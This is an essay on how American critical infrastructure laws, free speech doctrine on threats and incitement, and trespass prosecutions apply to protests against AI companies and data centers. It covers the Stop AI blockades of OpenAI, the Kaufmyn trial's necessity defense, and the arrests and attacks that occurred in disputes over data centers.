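# Legal protection of AI facilities and the risk of criminalizing safety advocacy

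## Protest, threat and critical infrastructure in American law

Critical infrastructure laws are state criminal statutes that raise the penalties for trespass, damage or disruption at listed facilities, such as pipelines, refineries and power stations. Legislators have begun to add data centers, which house the computers that run artificial intelligence. Supporters want to protect the buildings and the people who work in them. Critics fear these laws will criminalize safety advocacy, meaning efforts to warn about, slow or restrain AI development through speech, research, organizing, litigation, disclosure or protest.

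Most opposition to data centers is ordinary politics. Bernard's *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (2026) counted almost 400 new data center bills in twelve months. Only about 11% of the bills before the 2026 legislatures dealt with new or larger incentives for developers, down from 32% in an earlier count. Some of the opposition has led to arrests. Tom's Hardware's *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting* (2026) cited a tally by the news site Futurism, which found that most of those arrested had acted peacefully. A little of the opposition is violent. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reported that gunfire hit the home of an Indianapolis official who supported a data center project there.

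### What the First Amendment protects, and where

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids government bodies, including Congress, state legislatures and city police departments, from abridging the freedom of speech. It does not restrict private parties such as OpenAI or the owner of a data center, so a protester's rights depend on whether the protest is on public or private property.

The First Amendment protects protest most strongly on public streets and sidewalks and in parks, which lawyers call traditional public forums. A city may regulate a protest's hour, route and volume there, but not its topic or viewpoint. A town council meeting is a limited public forum, opened for a particular purpose, so the council may hold speakers to the agenda and give each of them three minutes. It must apply the same time limit to a data center's opponents and supporters. Visitors to a private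 lobby have no First Amendment right to stay, as the Supreme Court established in cases about shopping malls, including *Lloyd Corp. v. Tanner* (1972). California and a few other states protect some speech in large malls under their own constitutions, but an office lobby or a fenced server hall is very different from a mall.

Trespass is punishable whatever the trespasser thinks about AI, because the crime consists of entering or staying without permission. The law treats blockades much the same way, even on public ground. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), the Supreme Court threw out the convictions of a minister who had led a civil rights march, but said that demonstrators have no right to cordon off a street or the entrance to a building. A year later, in *Adderley v. Florida*, it upheld by five votes to four the trespass convictions of students who had protested on the grounds of a county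 jail.

People who practice civil disobedience, openly breaking a law without violence to make a political point, often accept conviction as part of the method. Others plead necessity, the claim that a greater, imminent harm justified the crime. American judges seldom let protesters present that defense to a jury, because protesters can nearly always vote, sue or petition instead.

Government may not, however, punish a trespasser more harshly because of the message. A rule is content-neutral if neither its application nor its justification depends on what anyone is saying. A ban on loudspeakers after 10 p.m. is content-neutral, while a ban on signs about data centers is content-based, and courts strike down nearly all content-based rules. Neutral rules face an easier test. They must serve a significant public interest, must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, and must leave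 people other good ways to reach their audience. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts's 35-foot exclusion zones around abortion clinics for failing this test.

Critical infrastructure laws appear neutral on their face because they list places, such as pipelines and data centers. Critics respond that everyone knows who protests at pipelines, and that legislators drew up the lists with those people in mind. Precedent gives critics a possible argument, since a neutrally worded law still counts as content-based if legislators adopted it because they disagreed with the message. But legislators' motives are hard to prove, especially when they can point to real sabotage.

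### True threats and incitement

Some categories of speech are unprotected no matter where the speaker is. Calvert (2023), in *Counterman v. Colorado*, calls them carveouts and notes that they typically evolve over decades. One is the true threat, a statement conveying that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. Another is incitement, which is speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action by others.

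Eighteen-year-old Robert Watts told a discussion group at a Washington rally in 1966 that he would not report for his draft physical. If the army ever made him carry a rifle, he added, "the first man I want to get in my sights is L.B.J." A jury convicted him of threatening the president. In *Watts v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction, treating the remark as political hyperbole. The justices considered the setting of a political debate, the remark's conditional wording, and the listeners' laughter.

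The modern incitement rule dates from the same year. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, had talked at a rally of possible "revengeance" against the government. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* the Court held that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only when the speaker intends to bring about imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it. The Court applied the imminence requirement in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973). As police cleared antiwar protesters from a street, a demonstrator shouted that they would take it later, or perhaps again. The Court saw at most a call for illegal action at some indefinite future time, and reversed his conviction.

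These rules leave room for frightening rhetoric. During a Black boycott of white merchants in Mississippi, Charles Evers of the NAACP told a crowd, "If we catch any of you going in any of them racist stores ..." The merchants sued and won a large judgment, which the Supreme Court overturned in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). The trial judge had found no violence after the speech. The Court wrote that if violence had followed, there would have been a substantial question whether Evers could be held liable.

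*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) settled a question these cases had left open, which was what the maker of a threat must have in mind. According to the opinions, which FindLaw reproduces, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages over two years to a local singer he had never met. She kept blocking him, and he kept opening new accounts. In one message he wrote, "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you." She stopped walking alone and canceled some of her performances. The Colorado courts had required proof only that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also show recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as threatening violence. They need not prove that the speaker wanted to frighten anyone.

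Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, presented the recklessness standard as a compromise. She reasoned that requiring some proof of the speaker's state of mind keeps people from censoring their own harmless speech, while requiring proof of intent would let too many dangerous people go free. She kept the intent requirement for incitement cases, which often grow out of political protest. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but thought the Court should not have approved recklessness for threats in general. She quoted a lower-court judge's warning that speakers on the fringes of society have more to fear, because a reasonable person is more likely to find their rhetoric threatening. The same concern applies to people who believe AI may kill everyone. They often talk about death, and a juror unfamiliar with their argument may hear "you are going to get us all killed" as a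 threat when the speaker meant it as a warning.

### Four statements about a data center

Suppose that at a county board meeting, before a vote on a data center, a resident tells the members, "Vote yes and you're finished in this town." This is protected speech. In that setting, it naturally means that they will lose the next election or be shunned by their neighbors, and they would be unlikely to hear it as a threat of violence. The case would be different if the resident held up a photograph of a member's house while speaking.

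Suppose a man who has never been to a data center posts online, "Somebody ought to burn that place to the ground." The post is not a true threat, because he announces no plan of his own. It is not incitement under *Brandenburg* and *Hess* either, because he has no crowd in front of him and names no time. If he had written "I'm going to burn it down", he could be prosecuted under a federal statute that makes it a crime to threaten by mail, phone or internet to destroy a building with fire or explosives. The Supreme Court has defined true threats in terms of violence against people, which fits an empty building badly, but a working data center is seldom empty.

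An organizer who shouts "Get in there and wreck the generators!" to forty people at a gate the guards have left open, some of them carrying hammers, is committing incitement. The organizer plainly intends the damage, the crowd can do it within a minute, and the hammers make it likely. The *Brandenburg* test covers lawless action, not only violence, so a shout to run in and sit on the floor might also qualify, although few prosecutors would need to charge incitement when they could charge the people who sat down.

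The hardest case is a text message from a stranger to a board member on the night before the vote: "We know which school your kids go to. Think hard about tomorrow." It contains no violent words, but a jury could still find it a true threat. Under *Counterman*, the case would depend on what the sender realized. A sender who saw how a parent would read the message and sent it anyway was reckless, which satisfies the standard. A sender who meant only that the children will have to live next to the facility, and never noticed the other reading, is not guilty but has to hope the jury believes that. Recent events make it harder to believe. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials as part of the national dispute, and a sender who follows the news knows how a board member will read such a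 message.

### Two meanings of "critical infrastructure"

Federal policy defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Congress wrote that definition in 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the government sorts such assets into 16 sectors, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates voluntary partnerships with their mostly private owners, who receive shared intelligence and free security services. The definition creates no crime. Officials have applied it loosely, listing even petting zoos and water parks in the federal asset database, which grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006.

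Data centers appear to count as critical infrastructure under federal policy already, though they have no sector of their own. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, notes that CISA includes them in its information technology sector, and congressional testimony in the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Data Centers, Telecommunications Networks, and Space-Based Systems* (2026) places them partly under communications as well. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls for making them a seventeenth sector, arguing that no federal agency now leads the response when someone attacks a data center. A separate sector would change who coordinates their defense, but it would not by itself expose a protester to a longer sentence.

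The federal critical infrastructure label has a limited effect on criminal law. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer terms for computer crimes against critical infrastructure. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 also counts a crime as terrorism, for the Department of Homeland Security's purposes, if it is potentially destructive of critical infrastructure and appears intended to coerce the public or the government. That definition sets no punishment, but it bears on whom the department's analysts think they should watch.

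In a state criminal statute, by contrast, the definition of critical infrastructure is part of the offense. A protester who climbs the fence of an ordinary warehouse to hang a banner commits simple trespass, in most states a misdemeanor that may well end in a fine. If the statute lists the facility, the same act can be a more serious misdemeanor or, in some states, a felony, which can bring more than a year in prison and a record that hurts her when she applies for jobs. State definitions vary, and a state's criminal code may not list a facility that CISA considers critical. The wording of new bills therefore matters, including that of ALEC's *Critical Infrastructure Security Act*, a 2026 model bill for state legislators to copy, which names data centers.

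The argument for heavier penalties rests on the harm an outage can cause. The testimony from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies describes a misconfiguration at Amazon Web Services in October 2025 that disrupted payment apps, airlines and banks, and may have cost the world economy billions of dollars in less than a day. A saboteur could cause a worse outage. That is a good reason to punish damage and disruption severely, but a weaker one to punish entry severely, since hanging a banner on a fence doesn't interrupt service. Defenders of the entry provisions reply that a guard at night cannot tell whether an intruder is carrying a banner or a bomb, and that sabotage starts with intrusion.

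### Chill, bias and retaliation

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or protest because they fear punishment. In *Counterman*, Justice Kagan wrote that this can happen because speakers are unsure where the legal line runs or because they worry that a court will mistakenly put them on the wrong side of it. Police attention can also deter speech, even if no one is charged. Sledge and Biddle obtained a document showing that police scan social media for posts against AI data centers (*Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*, 2026). Evidence is needed to establish how much speech such measures deter, and courts do not accept fear alone as grounds for a lawsuit. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by activists who objected to Army surveillance but could show no harm more specific than that fear.

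Two doctrines let courts strike down a law as written, partly to keep it from deterring protected speech. A law is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. It is overbroad if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech along with conduct the state may punish.

Viewpoint discrimination occurs when the government treats people differently because of the opinions they express. A council rule against all clapping is neutral, but a council violates the First Amendment if it ejects people for applauding opponents of a data center while allowing applause for its supporters.

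Selective prosecution means charging some people while sparing others in the same position for an impermissible reason, such as their views or race. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the Supreme Court freed a Chinese laundry owner because San Francisco had refused permits for wooden laundries to about two hundred Chinese applicants while granting them to nearly everyone else. Defendants rarely win on this claim because courts require strong proof that prosecutors knowingly spared comparable offenders.

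Vindictive prosecution means charging someone to punish them for exercising a legal right. The classic case is *Blackledge v. Perry* (1974). A North Carolina prisoner convicted of misdemeanor assault exercised his right to a new trial, and the prosecutor responded by obtaining a felony indictment for the same fight. The Supreme Court presumed vindictiveness, but it has been slower to do so when prosecutors add charges before trial, when most protesters decide whether to plead guilty.

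## The chained doors at OpenAI, 2025–2026

Stop AI, a small activist group in the San Francisco Bay Area, soon tested these rules against an AI company. The group believes AI development will probably end in human extinction and wants a permanent, worldwide ban on it. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, came from Pause AI, a group with similar fears. According to Fortune (2026), they fell out with Pause AI because they wanted to break the law openly, which Pause AI explicitly rejects. "I kicked them out," said Holly Elmore, who leads Pause AI's US branch. Reichstadter had a long record of civil disobedience. In 2022 he chained himself to a security fence and climbed a Washington bridge to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

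### The blockades

A trial notice that Stop AI posted online lists three blockades in the autumn of 2024. On September 12, members blocked the road in front of an OpenAI building on Third Street. On September 24 and October 21, they blocked the entrance to another OpenAI office, on Florida Street. Prosecutors charged Kirchner and Reichstadter, who already planned to raise a necessity defense. The two men were still awaiting trial when the group returned to Third Street with a chain.

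Stop AI held the protest outside OpenAI's headquarters on Saturday, February 22, 2025. The group had said beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. Kirchner spoke through a bullhorn, and Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" before he ran a steel chain through the handles of the front door and locked it. KQED, the local public broadcaster, reported that the offices were closed that day. Several members sat down in front of the door, including Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for about forty years.

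According to the SF District Attorney's press release *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, OpenAI then called 911, and officers told the protesters that they were on private property but could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, and the police cited them and cut the chain. The officers' offer made it hard to argue that the police were suppressing a message, because the group could have delivered it from the sidewalk.

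The defendants admitted that they had blocked the doors and wanted a trial to publicize their cause, KQED reported. In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office served Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a subpoena to testify while he was on stage at a San Francisco theater. In a statement published in Futurism's *Legal Trouble*, a spokesperson for the office called Altman a potential witness and said that investigators had already tried to serve him at his headquarters and through the company's online portal. His lawyers fought the subpoena, and the court quashed it in December.

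Reichstadter was still awaiting trial, and after an earlier arrest a judge had ordered him to stay away from OpenAI's premises. On December 3 he announced on X that he would keep protesting there, and the next day police arrested him outside the headquarters. The county jail was holding him without bond when KQED reported the arrest. When a protester is under such an order, police need to show only that he came back, not that he blocked anything, and he can be jailed before a jury hears the original charge.

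### Four misdemeanors and fourteen days

Kaufmyn was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. In June 2026 a jury convicted her on four counts, none of which depends on what kind of company occupies the building.

| Count | California Penal Code | What it covers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfering with a business | 602.1(a) | Obstructing a business open to the public, and refusing to leave when the owner or police ask | 90 days in jail and a $400 fine |
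| Trespass with intent to interfere | 602(k) | Entering land in order to obstruct the lawful business there | 6 months and $1,000 |
| Unlawful assembly | 407 (408 sets out the offense) | Gathering with at least one other person to do something unlawful | 6 months and $1,000 |
| Refusal to disperse | 409 | Staying at a riot or unlawful assembly after a lawful warning | 6 months and $1,000 |

The maximum jail terms add up to 21 months, but California does not allow two punishments for a single act. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that she faced up to a year in jail. The press release uses the word "riot" only because section 409 covers both riots and unlawful assemblies.

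Her sentence was far below the maximum. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported that she received fourteen days in jail, of which she would serve seven because of time credits, along with fines and fees that she could work off through 128 hours of community service. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said Judge Michael Begert had dismissed the business interference charge "because of first amendment issues." Mishaan probably meant the count under section 602.1, which exempts anyone engaged in constitutionally protected activity. If so, the judge applied a safeguard for protest in the ordinary law that the jury had not applied.

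The sentence also barred Kaufmyn from coming within 20 yards of OpenAI's headquarters, a distance that includes the sidewalk where the police had invited her to protest. She was convicted of trespassing on the property, but the order also keeps her from protesting where she could do so legally. Mishaan said they would challenge the order. The clinic zones in *McCullen* kept everyone out, but judges have more latitude to restrict one person whom a jury has convicted.

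Kaufmyn reported to jail on Friday, August 14, according to IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026), which described her as the first person believed to have been jailed for an anti-AI protest. The same county had jailed Reichstadter in December, so Kaufmyn was, more precisely, the first to serve a sentence for such a protest.

The sentence did not deter her, and it brought Stop AI more attention than the trial had. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to attend the group's press conference on the first morning of the trial. In August, journalists in Britain and Israel covered her imprisonment, and she gave an interview from jail for Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. She said the group was shifting its protests from AI companies to City Hall, but that the shift had begun before the stay-away order. This coverage would not show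 whether her case deterred other people from protesting.

### The necessity defense

Kaufmyn's defense was that she had blocked the doors to prevent something worse. In California a defendant who pleads necessity must prove six things, each more likely than not:

1. She acted in an emergency, to prevent significant harm to herself or someone else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
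4. She actually believed the act was necessary.
5. A reasonable person in her position would have believed so too.
6. She had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

The jury may consider the defense only if the judge finds enough evidence for every element.

She could meet some of the elements with little difficulty. She was a retired teacher and had not started the race to build advanced AI. She had told reporters that she was willing to go to jail, so her sincerity was hard to doubt. A chained door can trap people in a fire, but the offices were closed, and the risk was small compared with the one she said she was trying to prevent.

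Whether a reasonable person would have agreed with her was more contested, which is why the defense subpoenaed Altman. He has said that the worst case for AI is "lights out for all of us," and in 2023 he signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. His testimony could have strongly supported the claim that her fears were reasonable. Without it, the defense called Stuart Russell, a Berkeley AI researcher who has long warned about the technology. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reported that a federal judge had kept Russell from discussing extinction before a different jury that spring, in Elon Musk's civil suit against his former partners at OpenAI. Kaufmyn's defense, unlike Musk's suit, depended on whether AI might kill everyone.

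Russell's testimony could support only part of her defense. The legal test is whether a reasonable person would have thought the blockade necessary, and someone can share all of Russell's worries without thinking that. Press accounts do not establish whether Judge Begert formally instructed the jurors on necessity. *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, reported that the jury was not convinced that her fear justified breaking the law.

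The claim of an emergency was the weakest part of the defense. In the usual example, an unlicensed driver rushes a bleeding child to the hospital, and the crime prevents a harm that is minutes away. Kaufmyn spoke of a "credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years," which is a probability spread over a long period. Reichstadter compared the world's position to being pushed toward a cliff and said that "no one knows how close that edge is." A prosecutor can respond that if no one knows where the edge is, no one can show that it was close on a particular Saturday in February 2025.

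The long time horizon also undermines the claim that she had no legal alternative, since a year leaves time for the political action and lawsuits that judges usually expect protesters to try. Kaufmyn said after her sentencing that Stop AI was turning to legislators because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies." From jail she listed surveillance, job losses and the war in Gaza as concerns alongside extinction, and people ordinarily petition their representatives about such matters.

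A chain on the front door of a closed office doesn't stop anyone from training a model, but Reichstadter argued that the blockades had drawn attention around the world, and that this attention might lead to a ban. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected that kind of reasoning from protesters who had splashed fake blood around a tax office in Tucson to oppose US policy in El Salvador. The court held that necessity never excuses breaking one law to protest a different law or policy, because only further decisions by other people could end the harm. State courts need not follow that ruling, but California has its own obstacle. In *People v. Garziano* (1991), an appeals court refused the necessity defense to anti-abortion trespassers because the abortions they wanted to stop were legal, as is building advanced AI.

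Stop AI's members have a serious reply to the objection that the harm is not imminent. Reichstadter wrote before his December arrest that "we do not know which day will be the last" on which people can still act. If the danger gives no warning, a person who waits until it is plainly imminent has waited too long. The legal scholar Paul Robinson made a similar point using a ship with a slow leak. The ship will not sink for days, but it will soon be too far out to return, and the captain refuses to turn back. Under a strict imminence requirement, the crew could not mutiny until it was too late to help. The Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on, avoids this problem by asking whether the act was necessary, without requiring that the harm be imminent.

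This is a good argument against requiring imminence, but it helps Kaufmyn less than it seems to. Robinson's crew has no legislature to appeal to, and its mutiny would bring the ship home. Kaufmyn's blockade could work only by persuading other people, which she was free to attempt from the sidewalk. A defense broad enough to cover her would also cover anyone who sincerely feared a distant catastrophe and had a respected expert to back up that fear, whatever the cause.

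### The lockdown of November 2025

Kirchner, one of the defendants, failed to appear at a court hearing on November 21, 2025, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. The same day, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over threats that the authorities attributed to him. Police warned that he might be violent.

According to KQED, Stop AI published a post the next day accusing Kirchner of assaulting a fellow member. The post said that the attack and his statements had made the group afraid that he "might procure a weapon" and use it against employees of AI companies. The members added that they still cared about him. Kirchner wrote on social media that he no longer had any connection with the group, and then he disappeared. Nobody in Stop AI had seen him since when Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026, and she used the livestreamed press conference to ask him to get in touch.

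The accusations against Kirchner remain unproven, and whether he made a true threat would depend on his words and on what he understood about them. But people working at OpenAI had good reason to be frightened. Nine months earlier, he had stood outside their headquarters with a bullhorn and said that the company should not exist. It is also fair to ask whether believing that a company is about to kill everyone might push a few people toward violence. Stop AI, which he co-founded, evidently thought the danger was real enough to warn the public about him.

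California law already treats threats and blockades differently. A serious threat to kill or badly injure someone can be a felony, with up to three years in prison, even if the speaker never goes near the building, while sitting in front of a door is a misdemeanor. Special penalties for trespass at AI facilities would have exposed Kaufmyn to harsher punishment but would not have applied to a threat made from somewhere else.

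### The Golden Gate Bridge case

The office of San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, was trying another blockade case at the same time. On April 15, 2024, protesters against US support for Israel's war in Gaza stopped their cars across the southbound lanes of the Golden Gate Bridge, linked their arms through pipes and held up traffic for about four hours. Jenkins said they had caused "extreme threats to the health and welfare of those trapped" there. That August her office charged 26 people. American Community Media's *Moral Conviction is Not Criminal Intent* gives the original total as 1,144 charges.

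Eight of the 26 faced felonies, but a judge threw out one of those cases. The other 18 faced only misdemeanors, and the courts diverted or dismissed their cases. The remaining seven still faced 57 charges when they went before a jury, including false imprisonment, which means unlawfully preventing someone from leaving. In 2024, KQED quoted the attorney Rachel Lederman as calling it "a bit far-fetched" to apply that charge to a traffic blockade.

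The defense argued that the protesters were trying to save lives in Gaza and so had no criminal intent. The prosecutor, Angela Roze, answered that the defense was confusing motive with intent. She told the jury that the protesters may have wanted to stop a genocide, but they intended to stop traffic. According to Mission Local (2026), she pointed out that they had met the night before, assigned roles and looked up legal justifications.

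On July 2, 2026, the jury convicted all seven defendants of false imprisonment, unlawful assembly and obstructing a thoroughfare. It deadlocked on felony conspiracy, with ten jurors for conviction and two against, and on trespass to interfere with a business, with eleven jurors for acquittal. Another jury had just convicted Kaufmyn on the same kind of trespass charge. A public defender estimated that each defendant faced a maximum of about five years, compared with fourteen or fifteen if the jury had convicted on every charge. The defense said it would appeal, and Jenkins said she would consider her next steps.

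The defendants also accused Jenkins of bias. They had tried to have her removed from the case, citing her meetings with Israeli consular officials in 2023 and her description of antiwar protesters as "pro-Hamas." One of their lawyers, Katherine Isa, said that nobody had faced felony conspiracy charges for blocking a bridge in this way before.

The bridge blockade trapped drivers for hours, while the Stop AI protesters blocked the door of an office that was already closed. That difference in harm could explain the felony charges in the bridge case. Jenkins's office may also have been harder on protest about Palestine than on protest about AI, but the Stop AI case doesn't show which explanation is right.

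Other bridge protests make better, though imperfect, comparisons. Protesters blocked the Golden Gate Bridge in 1989 over AIDS and in 2020 after the police killing of George Floyd, and neither group faced felony charges. However, Mission Local describes those disturbances as comparatively minor, and Jenkins was not yet district attorney. The closest match is the November 2023 blockade of the Bay Bridge, which happened while she was in office. The cause was the same, and Isa said that protests there had also stopped traffic for four hours. Yet the 78 people arrested ended up paying a small amount of restitution to one person with a medical bill. That suggests Jenkins was not charging felonies simply because of what the protesters believed. Her office may have wanted to stop a tactic it had seen twice in five months, but critics who warned of a chilling effect would object to that motive as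 well. None of this comes close to the proof that courts require for selective prosecution.

The two cases show how much depended on the prosecutor's choice of charge. California allows prosecutors to charge an agreement to commit a misdemeanor as a felony. Stop AI had announced its blockade in advance, brought a chain and prepared a legal justification, and Roze used the same kind of evidence to argue conspiracy against the bridge protesters. Jenkins's office could have made that argument against the people outside OpenAI, but at Kaufmyn's trial it pursued only four misdemeanors.

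## Arrests, attacks and police monitoring in the data center disputes

Stop AI's members were protesting against AI itself, but a much larger movement opposes the data centers that run it, mostly because of the power, water and land they use. Stan's *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (2026) reported that the number of local opposition groups had doubled to 833, across 49 states, and that they had blocked or delayed 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026, as many as in all of 2025. It can be hard to tell whether protests caused a cancellation. Rogelberg (2026) described a developer that dropped a 250-megawatt campus in Wake County, North Carolina, after residents protested and petitioned, but the developer blamed a change in zoning rules. Arnold & Porter's *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026) reported that local moratoria had spread to most states,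 and Engelfried's *The data center backlash that’s uniting America* (2026) reported that New York's legislators had passed a statewide one. ACLED, a research group that tracks protest and political violence, counted close to 75 demonstrations by early May, more than 40% of them in April, in its *United States and Canada Overview* (2026). Truthout reported a wider range of complaints, including surveillance, the use of AI to choose military targets and, at the extreme, human extinction.

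### Thirty-seven arrests

In *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers*, published on August 3, Wilkins (2026) reported that Futurism had counted at least 37 arrests so far that year. He also counted 12 cases in which police had stepped in to keep protesters or speakers away from officials, and thought the real number was much higher because such cases seldom make the news. His remark suggests that Futurism built its tally from news coverage. The 37 arrests are therefore a minimum and probably an unrepresentative sample, since reporters are more likely to cover a farmer's arrest than that of a man who cut a fence. The tally also covers only people protesting against data centers, so it can't show whether police treat supporters more leniently.

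Morales (2026) wrote in *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far* that most of those arrested had broken only "petty rules." Five cases reported in the press partly support this claim.

| Place | Alleged conduct | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Claremore, Oklahoma | Speaking past a three-minute limit | Trespass |
| Hobart, Indiana | Refusing to give a name before speaking | Criminal trespass and disorderly conduct |
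| Emporia, Kansas | Clapping after the mayor forbade it, then refusing to leave | Dropped by late August |
| Imperial County, California | Threatening an official at a meeting, among other things | Trespass, disturbing the peace, resisting arrest and threatening a public official |
| Dixon, Illinois | Frightening a data center's promoter while organizing a protest at his home | Felony intimidation and felony stalking |

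The incidents in Claremore, Hobart and Emporia began when someone broke a meeting rule, while authorities in Imperial County and Dixon alleged more serious conduct. Ismael Arvizu, the man arrested in Imperial County, listed the charges himself in a Los Angeles Times story republished by ArcaMax, and said that officials were trying "to keep our voices suppressed."

All five disputes concerned a public meeting or a private home, and none of the alleged conduct took place at a data center, so a critical infrastructure law would have made no difference. A Dutch protest was closer to what sponsors of such laws have in mind. Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* reported that police there seized break-in tools and items they suspected protesters had stolen from the construction site.

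### How a broken rule becomes a crime

On February 17, 2026, Oklahoma farmer Darren Blanchard spoke to the Claremore City Council against a proposed data center called Project Mustang. He ran a few seconds over his three minutes, according to 404 Media's *Farmer Arrested for Speaking Too Long at Datacenter Town Hall*. The city had him arrested and taken to the county jail, then charged him with trespassing. Tom's Hardware reported that he had been trying to hand paperwork to the councilors. Blanchard said he would fight the charge. Residents were already upset because they had learned of the project from a Facebook leak and then discovered that officials had signed nondisclosure agreements. Meggie Froman-Knight, the city's economic development head, said that such agreements are lawful and routine, and let officials check a company's information without exposing its secrets.

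A speaker who runs over time can commit trespass by staying after an officer orders them out, even in a public building. The charge then rests on the refusal to leave, and the few extra seconds of speech hardly matter. Something similar happened in Hobart in May. Pablo Payan, a maintenance manager, wouldn't identify himself for the record before speaking about a planned Amazon data center, and officers began to escort him out. He says they arrested him after he asked why. He called it "a flex of power."

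In Emporia, Mayor Becky Smith warned the audience at a July meeting against "snapping, clapping" and "rude comments" (Carroll, 2026, *Teacher Arrested for Clapping at Data Centre Meeting in US*). Lux Claridge, a physics teacher, clapped for a speaker who had criticized the project, claimed a right to do so, and dared the police to "drag me out," which they did. Officials said Claridge had refused to leave, requiring officers to use physical force. 404 Media later reported that the authorities had dropped the charges.

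Smith's ban on rude comments was harder to defend legally than her ban on clapping, because officials tend to find criticism rude and seldom find praise rude. In *Ison v. Madison Local School District* (2021), a federal appeals court struck down an Ohio school board's ban on "abusive," "personally directed" and "antagonistic" remarks for that reason. The board's presiding officer had used the ban to cut off parents who objected to arming school staff.

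People arrested at meetings can also sue for retaliation, but these claims are hard to win. In *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), the Supreme Court held that an officer who had probable cause for an arrest will usually defeat the claim, even if he disliked what the person was saying. It made an exception for minor offenses that police often see but rarely make arrests for. In *Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024), the Court let a Texas councilwoman rely on that exception. She had searched a decade of local records for the charge against her and found no case like her own.

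Blanchard's best evidence would be recordings of earlier council meetings. He would have a serious case if Claremore had let other speakers, especially supporters of the project, finish their sentences after their time ran out, but no case if it had removed everyone who ran over. The same test applies in Emporia, where it matters whether anyone who clapped for the developer was treated differently. Everyone in these cases opposed data centers, but so do most people who attend such meetings, so the arrests alone don't prove bias.

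The charges in Dixon are much more serious. According to an opinion article in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, Harley Delander used Facebook to organize a protest outside the home of Tom Demmer, a former Republican state legislator who is promoting a 387-acre data center site. Police arrested Delander 12 hours later and said his communications had "knowingly and willfully" caused Demmer to fear for his family's safety. According to the article, police had produced no credible evidence of planned violence.

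Demmer's fear should be taken seriously, especially after that year's shooting in Indianapolis, but fear alone doesn't make a statement a true threat. Much depends on what Delander wrote and whether he realized it might sound violent. If he only invited people to picket, Illinois has a narrower law that makes picketing a home a misdemeanor. The Supreme Court upheld a similar local ban in *Frisby v. Schultz* (1988), reasoning that people can't escape a crowd at their front door. Such laws protect families regardless of what the picketers believe or intend.

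### Attacks on homes

At about 12:45 a.m. on April 6, 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city-county councilor. Gibson and his eight-year-old son were inside, and neither was hurt. The attacker left a note on the doorstep that read "NO DATA CENTERS," as CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times* reported. Gibson had backed a data center project in the city's Martindale-Brightwood neighborhood that officials had approved days earlier. Police told WFYI (2026) that they considered the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident," and the FBI joined the investigation. The press has not reported an arrest.

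Indiana prosecutors could charge the gunman under existing state law. Firing into an occupied house is a felony punishable by up to six years in prison, and attempted murder carries 20 to 40 years.

Four days later, on April 10, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's San Francisco home and set an exterior gate on fire. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, of the attack. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and told security guards he wanted to burn it down and kill everyone inside. He was carrying a document with the names and addresses of AI executives, according to the prosecutors' account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Nobody was injured at either place.

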